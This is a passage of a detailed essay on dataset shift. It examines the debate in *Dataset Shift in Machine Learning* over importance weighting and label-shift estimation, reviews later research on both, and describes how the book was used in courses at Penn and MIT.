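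Kolmogorov consistency is too weak to support his conclusion. Bayesian linear regression is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that allows only straight lines, so it has this property too. With a vague prior, it still fits a line very close to $y=3x-1$ to the four points and misses both test outputs by about 1. Kolmogorov consistency guarantees only that unlabelled inputs have no influence, and whether the labelled ones lead to the right curve depends on the kernel.

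Storkey contrasts this with the support vector machine. A linear one maximises a product that has a factor $e^{-\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)}$ for each labelled example. To read this factor as the probability of the label $y$, we have to divide it by its sum over both labels,

$$Z(w)=e^{-\max(0,\,1-w\cdot x)}+e^{-\max(0,\,1+w\cdot x)},$$

and then multiply by $Z(w)$ again to keep the product the same. If nobody knows the label, the two probabilities add up to one, but $Z(w)$ remains. It equals 0.74 if the input lies exactly on the classifier's boundary and 1.14 if $w\cdot x=1$. An unlabelled input therefore favours boundaries that stay away from it, and the model depends on $p(x)$.

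Predictions depend on unlabelled examples under the probabilistic reading, but not under the usual training procedure, which takes only labelled examples. This difference does not show that a flexible support vector machine needs weights, and Hein argues in chapter 3 that it doesn't if there is enough data.

### Hansen's Bayesian version

In chapter 4, Lars Kai Hansen asks which predictor has the lowest expected squared error if nature draws the true parameters $\theta$ from a known prior. For training and test data from the same distribution, the answer is

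$$f(x,D)=\int E[y|x,\theta]\,p(\theta|x,D)\,d\theta,\qquad p(\theta|x,D)\propto p(x|\theta)\,p(D|\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The predictor averages over parameter values according to how well they explain both the training data and the test input. Hansen calls this Bayesian transduction. Importance weights do not appear in the formula or in the versions he derives for shifted data.

Unlabelled inputs matter only if some parameters affect both $p(x)$ and $p(y|x)$. A naive Bayes spam filter has such parameters, because the frequency of "prize" in each kind of mail helps determine both how many messages contain the word and how likely those messages are to be spam. An ordinary regression has none, so unlabelled inputs don't help it. Storkey says the same of Gaussian processes. Hansen says unlabelled examples should get full weight when there are shared parameters and the model is correct, but he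 cites earlier experiments in which giving them less weight usually worked better. He explains that in a misspecified model the unlabelled examples, which usually far outnumber the labelled ones, can pull the parameters away from the values that fit the labels.

Hansen also tried a misspecified model, fitting a straight line to the curve $\sin(x)/x$. He points out that under covariate shift the best line moves even though the true curve doesn't, as it moved from $3x-1$ to $5x-6$ above, so someone who can only use lines sees what looks like a change in $p(y|x)$. He therefore lets the line's parameters drift. The learner had 1,000 old examples, with inputs centred on 1.5, and ten new labelled ones. One prior pulled the new line towards the old one, while the other pulled it towards zero and made no use of the old data.

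In 50 trials with the new inputs centred on 3, the drift prior gave consistently lower errors than the other prior, sometimes by a large margin. When the new inputs were centred on 4.5, it did no better and sometimes worse. Old data can therefore help a misspecified model without importance weights if the shift is small. But Hansen did not test a weighted fit, and his method needs labelled test data, while weighting doesn't.

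### Hein on capacity

Hein reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers. A Bayes consistent classifier approaches the lowest possible error rate as data accumulate, whatever the distribution. Nearest-neighbour methods and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel can have this property. Such a classifier can fit each region almost separately, so it does not have to trade errors in one region against errors in another. Hein concludes that under covariate shift, and with enough data, weighting neither helps nor harms such a classifier. He considers weighting very important for a classifier with low capacity.

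He illustrates the difference with a checkerboard of four squares, in which neighbouring squares have opposite labels. Two neighbouring squares contain 80% of the training inputs, and one of the other two contains 70% of the test inputs. He trained two support vector machines on 200 unweighted examples and repeated this 20 times.

| Kernel | Error on the training distribution | Error on the test distribution |
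|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.8% | 72.4% |
| Gaussian | 5.3% | 7.9% |

A straight boundary between the two crowded squares misclassifies the other two, so its error is 20% on the training distribution and 80% on the test distribution. With perfect weights, a linear classifier could predict the label of the square that dominates the test data and have an error of 20%, or slightly less with a better-placed boundary. Weighting would have helped the linear classifier a lot, but changing the kernel helped more. The experiment supports Storkey on that point, although even the two sparser squares contained about 20 training examples each on average, which is generous for such a simple pattern.

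### The replies in chapter 11

The book closes with short comments from five of its authors. The editors note that the chapter is not a discussion, because each author wrote without knowing what the others were writing. Even so, three of the comments bear directly on Storkey's argument.

Sugiyama accepts that ordinary maximum likelihood finds the right answer, given enough data, if the model is correct or more complex than it needs to be. But he objects that users first have to find such a model. Very complex models have too much variance, so a user has to compare several candidates, some of which will be too simple. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation gives badly biased scores for the ones that are too simple. He concludes that weights are "indispensable" for choosing a model even if the chosen model doesn't need them. This is the best reply to Storkey, because Sugiyama accepts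 his premise. But "indispensable" is too strong. A user can instead compare the candidates on some labelled test examples, which Storkey thinks almost everyone should collect.

Shimodaira agrees that a sufficiently complicated model would avoid the problem, but thinks people rarely have one. His example is molecular evolution, where researchers infer how species branched from one another by modelling changes in DNA. They keep making their models more elaborate, but DNA data accumulate faster, so the models are always far from the truth relative to the amount of data. Users also tend to prefer models with a modest number of parameters because they want to interpret them. He adds that he stopped working on covariate shift about ten years earlier, partly because he had no good application for it.

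Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, the differences between weighted and unweighted training were "fairly small, and not always advantageous". He repeats chapter 8's finding that weighting helps more when the model is deliberately simple, and gives the linear classifiers used in brain imaging as an example. He says weighting also mattered more in local learning, which concerns one or a few test points at a time.

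All three accept Storkey's mathematics. They disagree with him about whether a typical user will have a correct model, which depends on the application and the amount of data.

### With unlimited data

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, examined a case that earlier theory had neglected, in which the model is flexible but still misspecified. They studied kernel ridge regression, which minimises

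$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v(x_i)\,(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where $v$ is any weighting function and the last term penalises complicated curves. The choice of kernel determines which curves are available, so the same analysis covers straight lines and much richer classes.

Their bound on the test error has two parts. The first shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the distance, at the test inputs, between the class's best fit to the inputs as weighted by $v$ and its best fit to the test inputs. In the running example without weights, these fits are $3x-1$ and $5x-6$. They differ by 1 at both test inputs, and more data does not reduce this difference. With the correct importance weights, the two fits are the same. They are also the same for every $v$ if the class contains the true curve.

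So weighting can matter for a flexible model too, which supports Shimodaira. But the bias lasts only if the class cannot get arbitrarily close to the true function, as with a kernel that has a fixed, finite number of features. One of their examples of misspecification, a class of smooth functions when the true function is not smooth, does not always meet this condition. Many smooth classes, including the Gaussian kernel's on a bounded region, can get as close as one likes to a function with a jump, as measured by average squared error, so the second part of the bound vanishes by their corollary. For the kernels that Storkey and Hein had in mind, the theory therefore supports their view.

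### With limited data

A flexible model that eventually converges to the right answer may still be far from it when data are limited. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) proved that when the importance weights are bounded, unweighted kernel ridge regression with a carefully chosen penalty converges at the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Simply minimising the training error over the function class is strictly worse under covariate shift, but not without it.

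This supports Storkey's point about fitting, but it also strengthens Sugiyama's reply, because someone has to choose that penalty, and ordinary cross-validation would select one that suits the training inputs.

When the weights have no upper limit, Ma and colleagues propose truncating them so that a few examples cannot dominate the fit. Gogolashvili and colleagues analyse a similar method, which replaces every weight above a threshold $D$ with $D$. If $D$ rises with the sample size at the right rate, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would without covariate shift. Truncation adds a little bias but reduces variance, as Shimodaira's flattened weights do. These results support partial weighting over full weighting, but they don't show that a flexible model can always do without weights.

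The strongest guarantee for unweighted fitting comes from Ge and colleagues, who proved that no method can do much better when the model is correct. They argue that this case is increasingly relevant because large modern models can express almost any relation, but their theorem covers fewer cases than that argument does. It requires a sample size above a threshold that grows with the number of parameters $d$. The threshold is on the order of $d^3$ for linear regression with a large shift and at least $d^4$ for their logistic regression example, though they say the second figure may be higher than necessary. With 100 parameters, $d^4$ is 100 million examples. The theorem also assumes that the inputs determine every parameter, which fails for a network with more parameters than training examples.

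Research on how much to weight continues. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages models fitted with different values of Shimodaira's exponent instead of picking one value. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) calculates the weights from a summary of the input that leaves out irrelevant details. If two equally common kinds of training message differ only in such a detail and would otherwise have weights of 0.2 and 1.8, both get a weight of 1. A theorem in the paper shows that this can lower the test error for a model with a fixed number of parameters, even a misspecified one. The theorem compares two ways of weighting, so it doesn't show whether a flexible model needs either.

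### Weights in deep networks

Deep networks, the flexible models that most people now use, can often classify every training example correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how weighting affects them. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network label more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labelled as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

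The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, where each model's label was the majority vote of nine networks trained from different random starting points. Among networks that differed only in their starting point, 78% agreed. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but this took over 100 passes through the training data, when three or four are usual.

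A small example shows why this happens. Suppose there is a positive example at $x=1$ with weight 256 and a negative one at $x=-1$ with weight 1. The classifier's score is $ax+b$, so the boundary lies at $-b/a$. For confident predictions logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the margin, so the total loss is about

$$256\,e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For any slope $a$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\log 256\approx2.77$. But increasing $a$ always lowers the loss further and moves the boundary back toward the midpoint. Without weights, the boundary would be at 0.

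| Slope $a$ | Boundary with loss $e^{-z}$ | Boundary with loss $1/z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.28 | −0.88 |
| 100 | −0.028 | −0.88 |
| 1,000 | −0.0028 | −0.88 |

The second column also explains why Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting. The penalty stops the slope from growing. Dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on an L2 penalty makes the effect of a weight depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained mathematically why the effect of weighting fades, in terms of the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach (*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, 2021).

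The experiments show that the weights stop affecting the network, but not that the unweighted network predicts well after a shift, so they do not prove Storkey right. Byrd and Lipton also weighted by class, which corrects for prior probability shift, where the right predictions can change. In one of their tests on ten classes of image, weighting improved accuracy under such a shift early in training, but the benefit then wore off. Losing the weights' effect was a failure in that test, though it would be harmless under covariate shift with a correct model.

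The effect also depends on the loss function, as the last column of the table shows. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall like a power of the margin, such as $1/z$, instead of exponentially. With these losses, the weights still affect the classifier even when it fits every training example. This supports Sugiyama's side to the extent that flexibility alone doesn't make weights irrelevant. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) takes the other side, as its title indicates. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) here means ordinary unweighted training.

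Sugiyama and his colleagues have tried to make weighting work in deep networks. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the usual two-step method works badly on complex data. They attribute this to a circular dependency, in which estimating good weights requires features from a trained network and training that network requires good weights. Their method alternates between estimating the weights and training the network. They report that it compared favourably with other leading methods on three standard data sets. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slowest step of that method, which solves a kernel mean matching problem for every small batch of examples.

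Both papers address shifts in the whole joint distribution, so $p(y|x)$ may change. Their success is not evidence against Storkey, who never claimed that an old conditional model would remain valid after such a change. It does show that weighting has uses in deep learning beyond covariate shift.

Direct tests on covariate shift are harder to find. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, found little difference in test accuracy across three experiments. Its authors suspect their data set was unsuitable for the question, so the result is weak evidence either way.

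### Where there are no training data

A flexible model can contain the true relation without the data being able to identify it. Every curve of the form

$$y=x^2+c\,x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

passes through all four training points, whatever the value of $c$. At $x=4$ it gives $16+24c$, which could be anything. The true curve, with $c=0$, is in the class, but all the others fit the training data equally well. Weighting cannot help to choose between them, because every curve has zero error on every training point.

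Storkey's argument therefore holds only if the model class contains the true curve and the training data, or prior assumptions, pick out that curve where the test inputs lie. A Gaussian process has such assumptions in its kernel, but with the usual Gaussian kernel its predictions far from the data return to the prior average, with wide error bars. The user can see that these predictions are uncertain but still does not get the right answer. Hein points out that, in general, no useful prediction is possible far from the data without further assumptions about how the data arose.

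When those assumptions are correct, ordinary fitting can succeed even where importance weights do not exist. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, the training inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the test inputs lie on a sphere of the same size whose centre is a distance $r$ away. The two spheres meet only in a set of probability zero, so there is no usable ratio $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$. The unweighted fit still has an expected excess loss of the order of $(d+r^2)/n$, because the log-odds are linear everywhere and the training inputs are enough to determine the slope. If the log-odds stopped being linear somewhere between the two spheres, the training data would look the same and the predictions could be badly wrong.

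## What unlabelled test data can reveal about a shift

Most of the book's methods use labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, and assume covariate shift. In chapter 11, Ben-David calls this assumption "practically vacuous" unless the developer also restricts how the labels can depend on the inputs.

### Why covariate shift is a weak assumption

Covariate shift constrains the labels only if the same input appears in both the training and the test data, which is rare. A filter that checks for 20 words has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million. If all were equally common, a new message would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching any of 1,000 training messages.

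In Ben-David's example, every training label is 1 and every test label is 0, as in the earlier case of odd and even hundredth digits. One fixed rule can produce both samples if their inputs come from different regions, so covariate shift holds but the training data don't help predict the test labels. The assumption of covariate shift becomes useful if the developer also assumes, for instance, that the labels roughly follow a linear function, because the training points then constrain the labels elsewhere.

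Ben-David objects to universal kernels for a similar reason. In theory, the mean of a universal kernel's features identifies a distribution exactly, but a developer can only estimate that mean from a finite sample. Ben-David points out that nothing limits how much relevant information the estimate loses. He is right about universality, but his objection is too harsh on kernel mean matching, because Chapter 8's result for losses that are linear in the kernel's features needs only an approximate match between the means. Linearity is the kind of restriction he asks for.

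*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gave Ben-David's argument a formal basis. His earlier error bound showed that learning can succeed if the training and test input distributions are close and some classifier in a limited class does well on both tasks. He and his colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If either is missing, then for any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the method at least a 50% chance of a test error of 50% or more.

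They also showed that weighting can be very helpful or disastrous on the same data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. All the test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 for every test input. With weights, only the training inputs above 0.9 count, and they all have label 1, so the classifier predicts 1 for every test input. Weighting therefore reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the test labels are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

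The proof constructs the bad case without changing $p(y|x)$ by interleaving the training and test inputs above 0.9 so that no input occurs in both. Exact weights would then be zero for all the training inputs there, leaving the developer with no data instead of misleading data. Weights estimated over whole intervals would not reveal the problem. Real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring inputs like this, but ruling it out requires an assumption beyond covariate shift.

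The difficulty remains even when the inputs overlap. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the necessary sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In the version Ben-David presents, no input is more than twice as common in the test distribution as in training, and the developer knows a very simple class that contains a perfect classifier for the test task. To get the error below 5% with 95% confidence, the two samples together may still have to contain $\sqrt{0.8\,|X|}$ examples, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. That is about 916 for a filter with 20 words and 940,000 for one with 40.

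More encouragingly, the same work shows that most of those examples can be unlabelled. Ben-David also describes a case where unlabelled test inputs are necessary. Suppose the developer needs a straight boundary because it is fast or easy to interpret, but no straight boundary fits everywhere. Several may do equally well on the training data, but the best one for the test data depends on where the test inputs are concentrated. If nearby inputs usually share a label, the developer can give each test input the label of its nearest training example, then fit a straight boundary to the newly labelled test inputs.

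### One change in the inputs, two explanations

Storkey's comment in chapter 11 concerns a different obstacle, the difficulty of knowing which shifts are possible. Without test labels, the developer has to infer the shift from the training and test inputs and any structure the training labels suggest.

As the toy spam filter showed, covariate shift and prior probability shift can explain the same change in the inputs. They can also lead to opposite decisions. In training, half the mail is spam, and "prize" occurs in 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Suppose the share of all mail containing "prize" rises from 35% to 50%. The table gives the chance that a message is spam under each explanation.

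| | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Message with "prize" | 86% | 96% |
| Message without it | 31% | 64% |

The filter should deliver messages without the word under covariate shift but block them under prior probability shift, because 80% of all mail would then be spam. A filter that blocks only messages with the word had a 25% error rate in training. Its error rate would now be 23% under covariate shift but 34% under prior probability shift, so the developer can't tell whether the filter has got better or worse. Collecting more unlabelled messages wouldn't help, because they would only confirm that half contain the word.

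*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Even someone who knows the training distribution and the distribution of test inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's test accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift determine $p_{te}(y|x)$ uniquely. In that case they could also work out the best possible classifier, so measuring accuracy without labels is in general as hard as finding the best predictor.

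Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior probability shift. If 70% of messages contained "prize", no share of spam could explain it, since the word occurs in only 60% of spam. Other words allow further checks. If "winner" occurs in 40% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and 80% of mail is spam, the word should occur in 33% of messages. A frequency of 20% would mean something else had changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, propose a test of this kind, which reweights the training examples by class and compares the average features of their inputs with those of the test inputs.

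No check on unlabelled test data can rule out covariate shift, because covariate shift allows $p(x)$ to change in any way. A developer who assumes covariate shift because the inputs have changed is therefore relying on evidence that any other kind of shift could also have produced.

### Recovering a new share of spam

If the developer has good reason to think that $p(x|y)$ is fixed, unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new $p(y)$. When a share $q$ of mail is spam, the word occurs in $0.6q+0.1(1-q)$ of all messages. Setting this equal to the observed 50% gives $q=0.8$. The correction for a known $p(y)$ then gives the probabilities in the last column of the table.

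Storkey's version also takes into account that a small sample leaves $q$ uncertain. He starts with a prior distribution over the possible values, written $\theta$, and updates it with the test inputs:

$$p(\theta|x_1,\dots,x_n)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}p_{tr}(x_i|y)\,p(y|\theta).$$

The sum is the probability of message $i$ if the share of spam is $\theta$. It covers both labels because the true label is unknown. (In the chapter's equation 1.12, the prior comes at the end, where a reader could mistake it for part of the product and count it once per message.) The prediction for a message is the average of the predictions for each $\theta$, weighted by the probability of that $\theta$.

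Suppose the developer considers three shares equally likely beforehand, and half of the test messages contain "prize".

| Share of spam, $\theta$ | Probability after 10 messages | Probability after 100 messages | Chance that a message without "prize" is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 36% | 1% | 31% |
| 80% | 58% | 99% | 64% |

After ten messages, a message without the word has an averaged 49% chance of being spam, so the filter would narrowly decide to deliver it. After 100 messages, the chance is 64% and the filter would block it. Someone who estimated $q$ from the ten messages and treated the estimate as exact would already have put the chance at 64%.

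The main drawback is that the method needs a model of $p(x|y)$. That is simple for one word, but Lipton and his co-authors point out that it may not be feasible for inputs such as images. Their solution is to replace the input with the output of any classifier, $\hat y$. If $p(x|y)$ is fixed, so is $p(\hat y|y)$, which gives

$$p_{te}(\hat y)=\sum_y p_{tr}(\hat y|y)\,p_{te}(y).$$

The left side is how often the classifier predicts each class on the test data. The probabilities $p_{tr}(\hat y|y)$ form a confusion matrix, which the developer can estimate from held-out training data. With $k$ classes, there are $k$ equations and $k$ unknown class shares.

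In Lipton and colleagues' example, a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Suppose, using made-up error rates, that it finds 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of patients without pneumonia. If the true rate in January is $q$, then $0.6q+0.0004(1-q)=0.05$, so $q$ is about 8.3%. The calculation can allow for the many cases the model misses because its miss rate is known and stable.

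The method works only if every class in the test data also occurs in the training data and the confusion matrix can be inverted. With two classes, the matrix can be inverted as long as the classifier flags one class more often than the other. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a better one gives a more precise estimate. With 100 test messages, half of them containing "prize", the toy filter's estimate of $q$ has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the word occurred in 55% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, the standard error would be about 50 points, making the estimate useless. The paper's error bound shrinks as the training and test samples grow. It doesn't depend on the number of features in each example, which is the method's main advantage over density estimation.

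The same idea gives a way to detect a shift. If $p(x|y)$ is fixed and the matrix can be inverted, the class shares have changed if and only if the distribution of the classifier's answers has changed. In an experiment on handwritten digits with half of the 5s missing from the training data, a test based on the classifier's answers detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test on the images. Lipton and his co-authors suggest correcting the classifier only after detecting a shift, because an unnecessary correction could make it worse.

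They learned after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had published the estimator in 1966. Storkey's section on prior probability shift doesn't mention the estimator, although it was more than forty years old when the book appeared.

Storkey's calculation can also use a classifier's probabilities in place of a model of $p(x|y)$ because, by Bayes' rule, $p_{tr}(x|y)$ is proportional to $p_{tr}(y|x)/p_{tr}(y)$ for a given $x$. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a maximum likelihood method of this kind, which Saerens and colleagues introduced in 2002. Unlike the confusion matrix method, it assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct, so poor calibration can make its estimates inaccurate. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls estimating the new class shares the most challenging step and uses three successive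 estimates.

All of these methods give a wrong answer if the assumption is wrong. If covariate shift caused the increase in "prize", 58% of mail is now spam, but the estimates from both Storkey's method and the confusion matrix would approach 80% as more unlabelled messages arrived.

Matching the inputs can also do harm when the share of each class differs between training and test data. Suppose a developer finds features with the same distribution in both data sets, so that any filter using them flags the same share $f$ of messages in each. If 50% of training mail and 80% of test mail is spam, the filter's error is at least $|f-0.5|$ in training and $|f-0.8|$ in the test, and the two errors add up to at least 30 percentage points. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao et al. proved a lower bound on the joint error of all methods that try to learn such features.

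### Predicting accuracy without labels

Despite their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues proposed a method for estimating accuracy that often works. It uses the classifier's confidence in each answer.

1. Measure the error rate on held-out training data, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence level that 10% of those examples fall below, say 0.7.
3. Estimate the test error as the share of test inputs with confidence below 0.7.

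They compared it with several other methods, including importance weighting based on the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, with the classifier calibrated on held-out training data.

| Test data | Importance weighting | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 0.8 |
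| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same subgroups as in training | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 18.3 |

The threshold was more accurate in every row, and its estimates for the first two rows were good enough to be useful. But the estimates were worst for new subgroups, where a developer would most want a warning. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether a given shift resembles the first row or the last.

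Recent work has tried to reduce this weakness. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying only on evidence from the model under evaluation, which becomes unreliable when the shift biases that model's predictions. It adds signals from a second model trained on much broader data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data, and most of its estimated error rates are within 0.1 of the true ones. This presumably works only if the mix stays similar. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that $p(y|x)$ is unchanged, and researchers have mostly studied them under strong assumptions about where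 the change comes from. Its method allows the population and the quality of the data to change together.

### What a few test labels add

Storkey's advice to collect some test labels before release follows from this. In chapter 11 he writes that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use predictions from a method for dataset shift without ever checking them in the test setting.

In the "prize" example, the developer could not identify the shift from any amount of unlabelled mail, but could do so fairly reliably from a few labels. Suppose the developer labels 20 random test messages that don't contain "prize". About 6 should be spam under covariate shift and about 13 under prior probability shift. If the developer chooses prior probability shift when 10 or more are spam, and covariate shift otherwise, the choice will be wrong about 6% of the time, whichever explanation is true. This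 assumes that one of the two is true, but a count far from both 6 and 13 would suggest that neither is.

Measuring the filter's accuracy takes more labels, but not an impractical number. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that estimating accuracy to within $\alpha$, with failure probability $\delta$, takes on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha^2$ fresh labelled examples. By a standard inequality, 185 random test messages are enough to estimate accuracy to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same number is enough whether the filter has one word or 200,000, and for any kind of shift, provided that the labelled messages come from the mail the filter will face.

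Rare failures require many more labels, but automatic labelling can reduce the number of true labels needed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests ways of limiting the probability of failures that testing has not yet found. Using only true labels took 3,045 on average. Adding imperfect automatic labels and correcting for their errors reduced this to 896, but another way of combining the two kinds of label increased it to 3,297.

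When test labels are unavailable, Storkey suggests using several labelled training sets from different times or places. A developer with a year of labelled mail can check whether $p(y|x)$ or $p(x|y)$ stayed the same from month to month, and can often reasonably expect the next change to be of the same kind. Most of the book's algorithms are for one labelled training set and one unlabelled test set. At the end of chapter 1, Storkey questions whether this is the best way to pose the problem, given how much data people now have.

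## How the book reached graduate courses

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* appears on a reading list at the University of Pennsylvania, whose website also held a copy, and on lecture slides at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Neither is clear evidence that students had to read it. How much students learn of a book's arguments can vary greatly depending on whether a lecturer requires it, suggests it as optional reading, puts a copy in a course folder, or cites it on a slide.

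### A reading list at Pennsylvania

In spring 2019, Insup Lee ran a seminar at the University of Pennsylvania on the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Lee (2019) described it in *CIS 700/002* as "more than a reading group". Students presented papers and carried out a project, and the course had no exams.

The reading list for the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 700-002* (2019) has four entries on dataset shift: the article by Moreno-Torres and his colleagues, two papers on detecting changes in data, and the book. A note beside the book reads "Particularly I.1, II.3, and III.8". These are Storkey's introduction, Hein's chapter on biased samples and the chapter on kernel mean matching, which together take up 80 of the 206 pages of main text. It is unclear from the list whether any of this was required, but someone evidently picked out chapters for the class, so the entry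 is closer to assigned reading than an ordinary bibliography entry is.

The selection gives students a classification of shifts, a theory of selection bias and a practical method. It omits chapters 6 and 7, which contain the book's fullest case for weighting, and chapter 11, where the authors comment on the disagreement. Students who read only the recommended chapters would get Storkey's objections to weighting and then a method for calculating the weights. They would still see some of the case for weighting, because Hein and Gretton both say that weights can help simple models. They would also find two incompatible definitions of sample selection bias, Storkey's in chapter 1 and Hein's in chapter 3.

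The seminar's website also had a PDF of the whole book, which made the other chapters easy to get but isn't evidence that anyone opened them.

James Weimer, a co-instructor, taught the topic at the University of Pennsylvania in two sessions scheduled for 5 and 7 February. His slides, *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems* (Weimer, 2019), begin with impromptu recaps of the readings, at two or three minutes each. Three students had the three articles and Weimer took the book, so no student is known to have prepared the book for that class. The reading list was last updated on 6 February, the day after the first session, so the advice about chapters may have come too late for that session.

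The slides include little of the book's detail. Weimer's definition of dataset shift has the same wording as the book's preface, but his three types of shift, including concept shift, come from Moreno-Torres and his colleagues. The slides omit Storkey's domain shift and source component shift. They also omit kernel mean matching, even though the reading list singles out the chapter on that method.

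The slides and the reading list both leave out Quiñonero-Candela, the first editor, and date the book to 2017. A search of syllabuses for his name would miss this course.

### Storkey's chapter at MIT

MIT's graduate course Machine Learning for Healthcare included a lecture on dataset shift each spring from 2020 to 2023. David Sontag taught the 2020 version. His *Lecture 10* reproduced two complete pages of Storkey's chapter. Page 8 has the example of smoking and lung cancer, and page 20 has the diagram of domain shift, with the misprint in its caption.

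Students therefore saw some of Storkey's own text, not just a citation. But Sontag used the two pages only to illustrate covariate shift and domain shift. Page 20 also covers source component shift, which Storkey calls "ubiquitous" and illustrates with factories and network traffic, but Sontag's list of types did not include it.

Sontag's third type was label shift, which he defined as a change in $p(y|x)$ "due to labels taking on a new meaning". His example was diabetes, where new diagnostic criteria can change who gets the label. The slide cites the book for this type, but Storkey has no such category. Sontag's type is closer to the definition-level shifts that Butler and colleagues added in 2026. His term is confusing because "label shift" now usually means prior probability shift.

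Later versions of the lecture partly fixed this. The table compares the 2020 slides with Sontag's from 2022 (*Lecture 13*) and Kellis's from 2023 (*Lecture 14*).

| | Sontag, 2020 | Sontag, 2022 | Kellis, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pages from Storkey's chapter | 8 and 20 | None | None |
| Types of shift that cite the book | Covariate, domain and label shift | Domain shift | Domain shift |
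| Meaning of "label shift" | Labels change their meaning | The share of each label changes | Both, on different slides |
| Storkey's six categories among the main types | Two | Three | Three |

The 2023 slides first define label shift in the usual way, but a later slide on testing for shift gives an example in which the meaning of "diabetes" has changed. If doctors have started to diagnose milder cases, the typical patient with the label is different too, so the usual correction for label shift fails.

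The later slides contain a modified version of Storkey's diagram for domain shift. His hidden $x_0$ becomes a set of latent features $U$, and an extra variable $D$ records which hospital or period the data come from. The new example is the switch from one system of diagnosis codes to another. It illustrates Storkey's idea well because students can see that the recorded inputs can change even if the patients' conditions do not.

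All three sets of slides also use a figure from chapter 1, in which a straight line is fitted to data from a curve. Storkey uses it in his argument against weighting, but at MIT it introduces the case for weighting. Students first see the line that would suit the test inputs, then the poor line learned from the training data, and finally the improvement from weighting.

Before showing the figure, the lecturers give a theorem in their slides that supports Storkey's conclusion, similar to Hein's result for flexible classifiers with unlimited data. They then point out that real data are limited, so one may have to use a simpler model, which is close to Shimodaira's reply in chapter 11. Students got the substance of the book's main disagreement, but the lecturers name Storkey only as the source of the figure and do not mention in the slides that he draws a different lesson from it.

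The slides also cover ideas from other chapters without citing the book for them. To calculate weights, the 2022 and 2023 versions start by labelling each input with the data set it came from, as chapter 9 does, and give separate density estimates as the alternative. To detect a shift, they use a later kernel test by Gretton and others, which compares average features much as kernel mean matching does.

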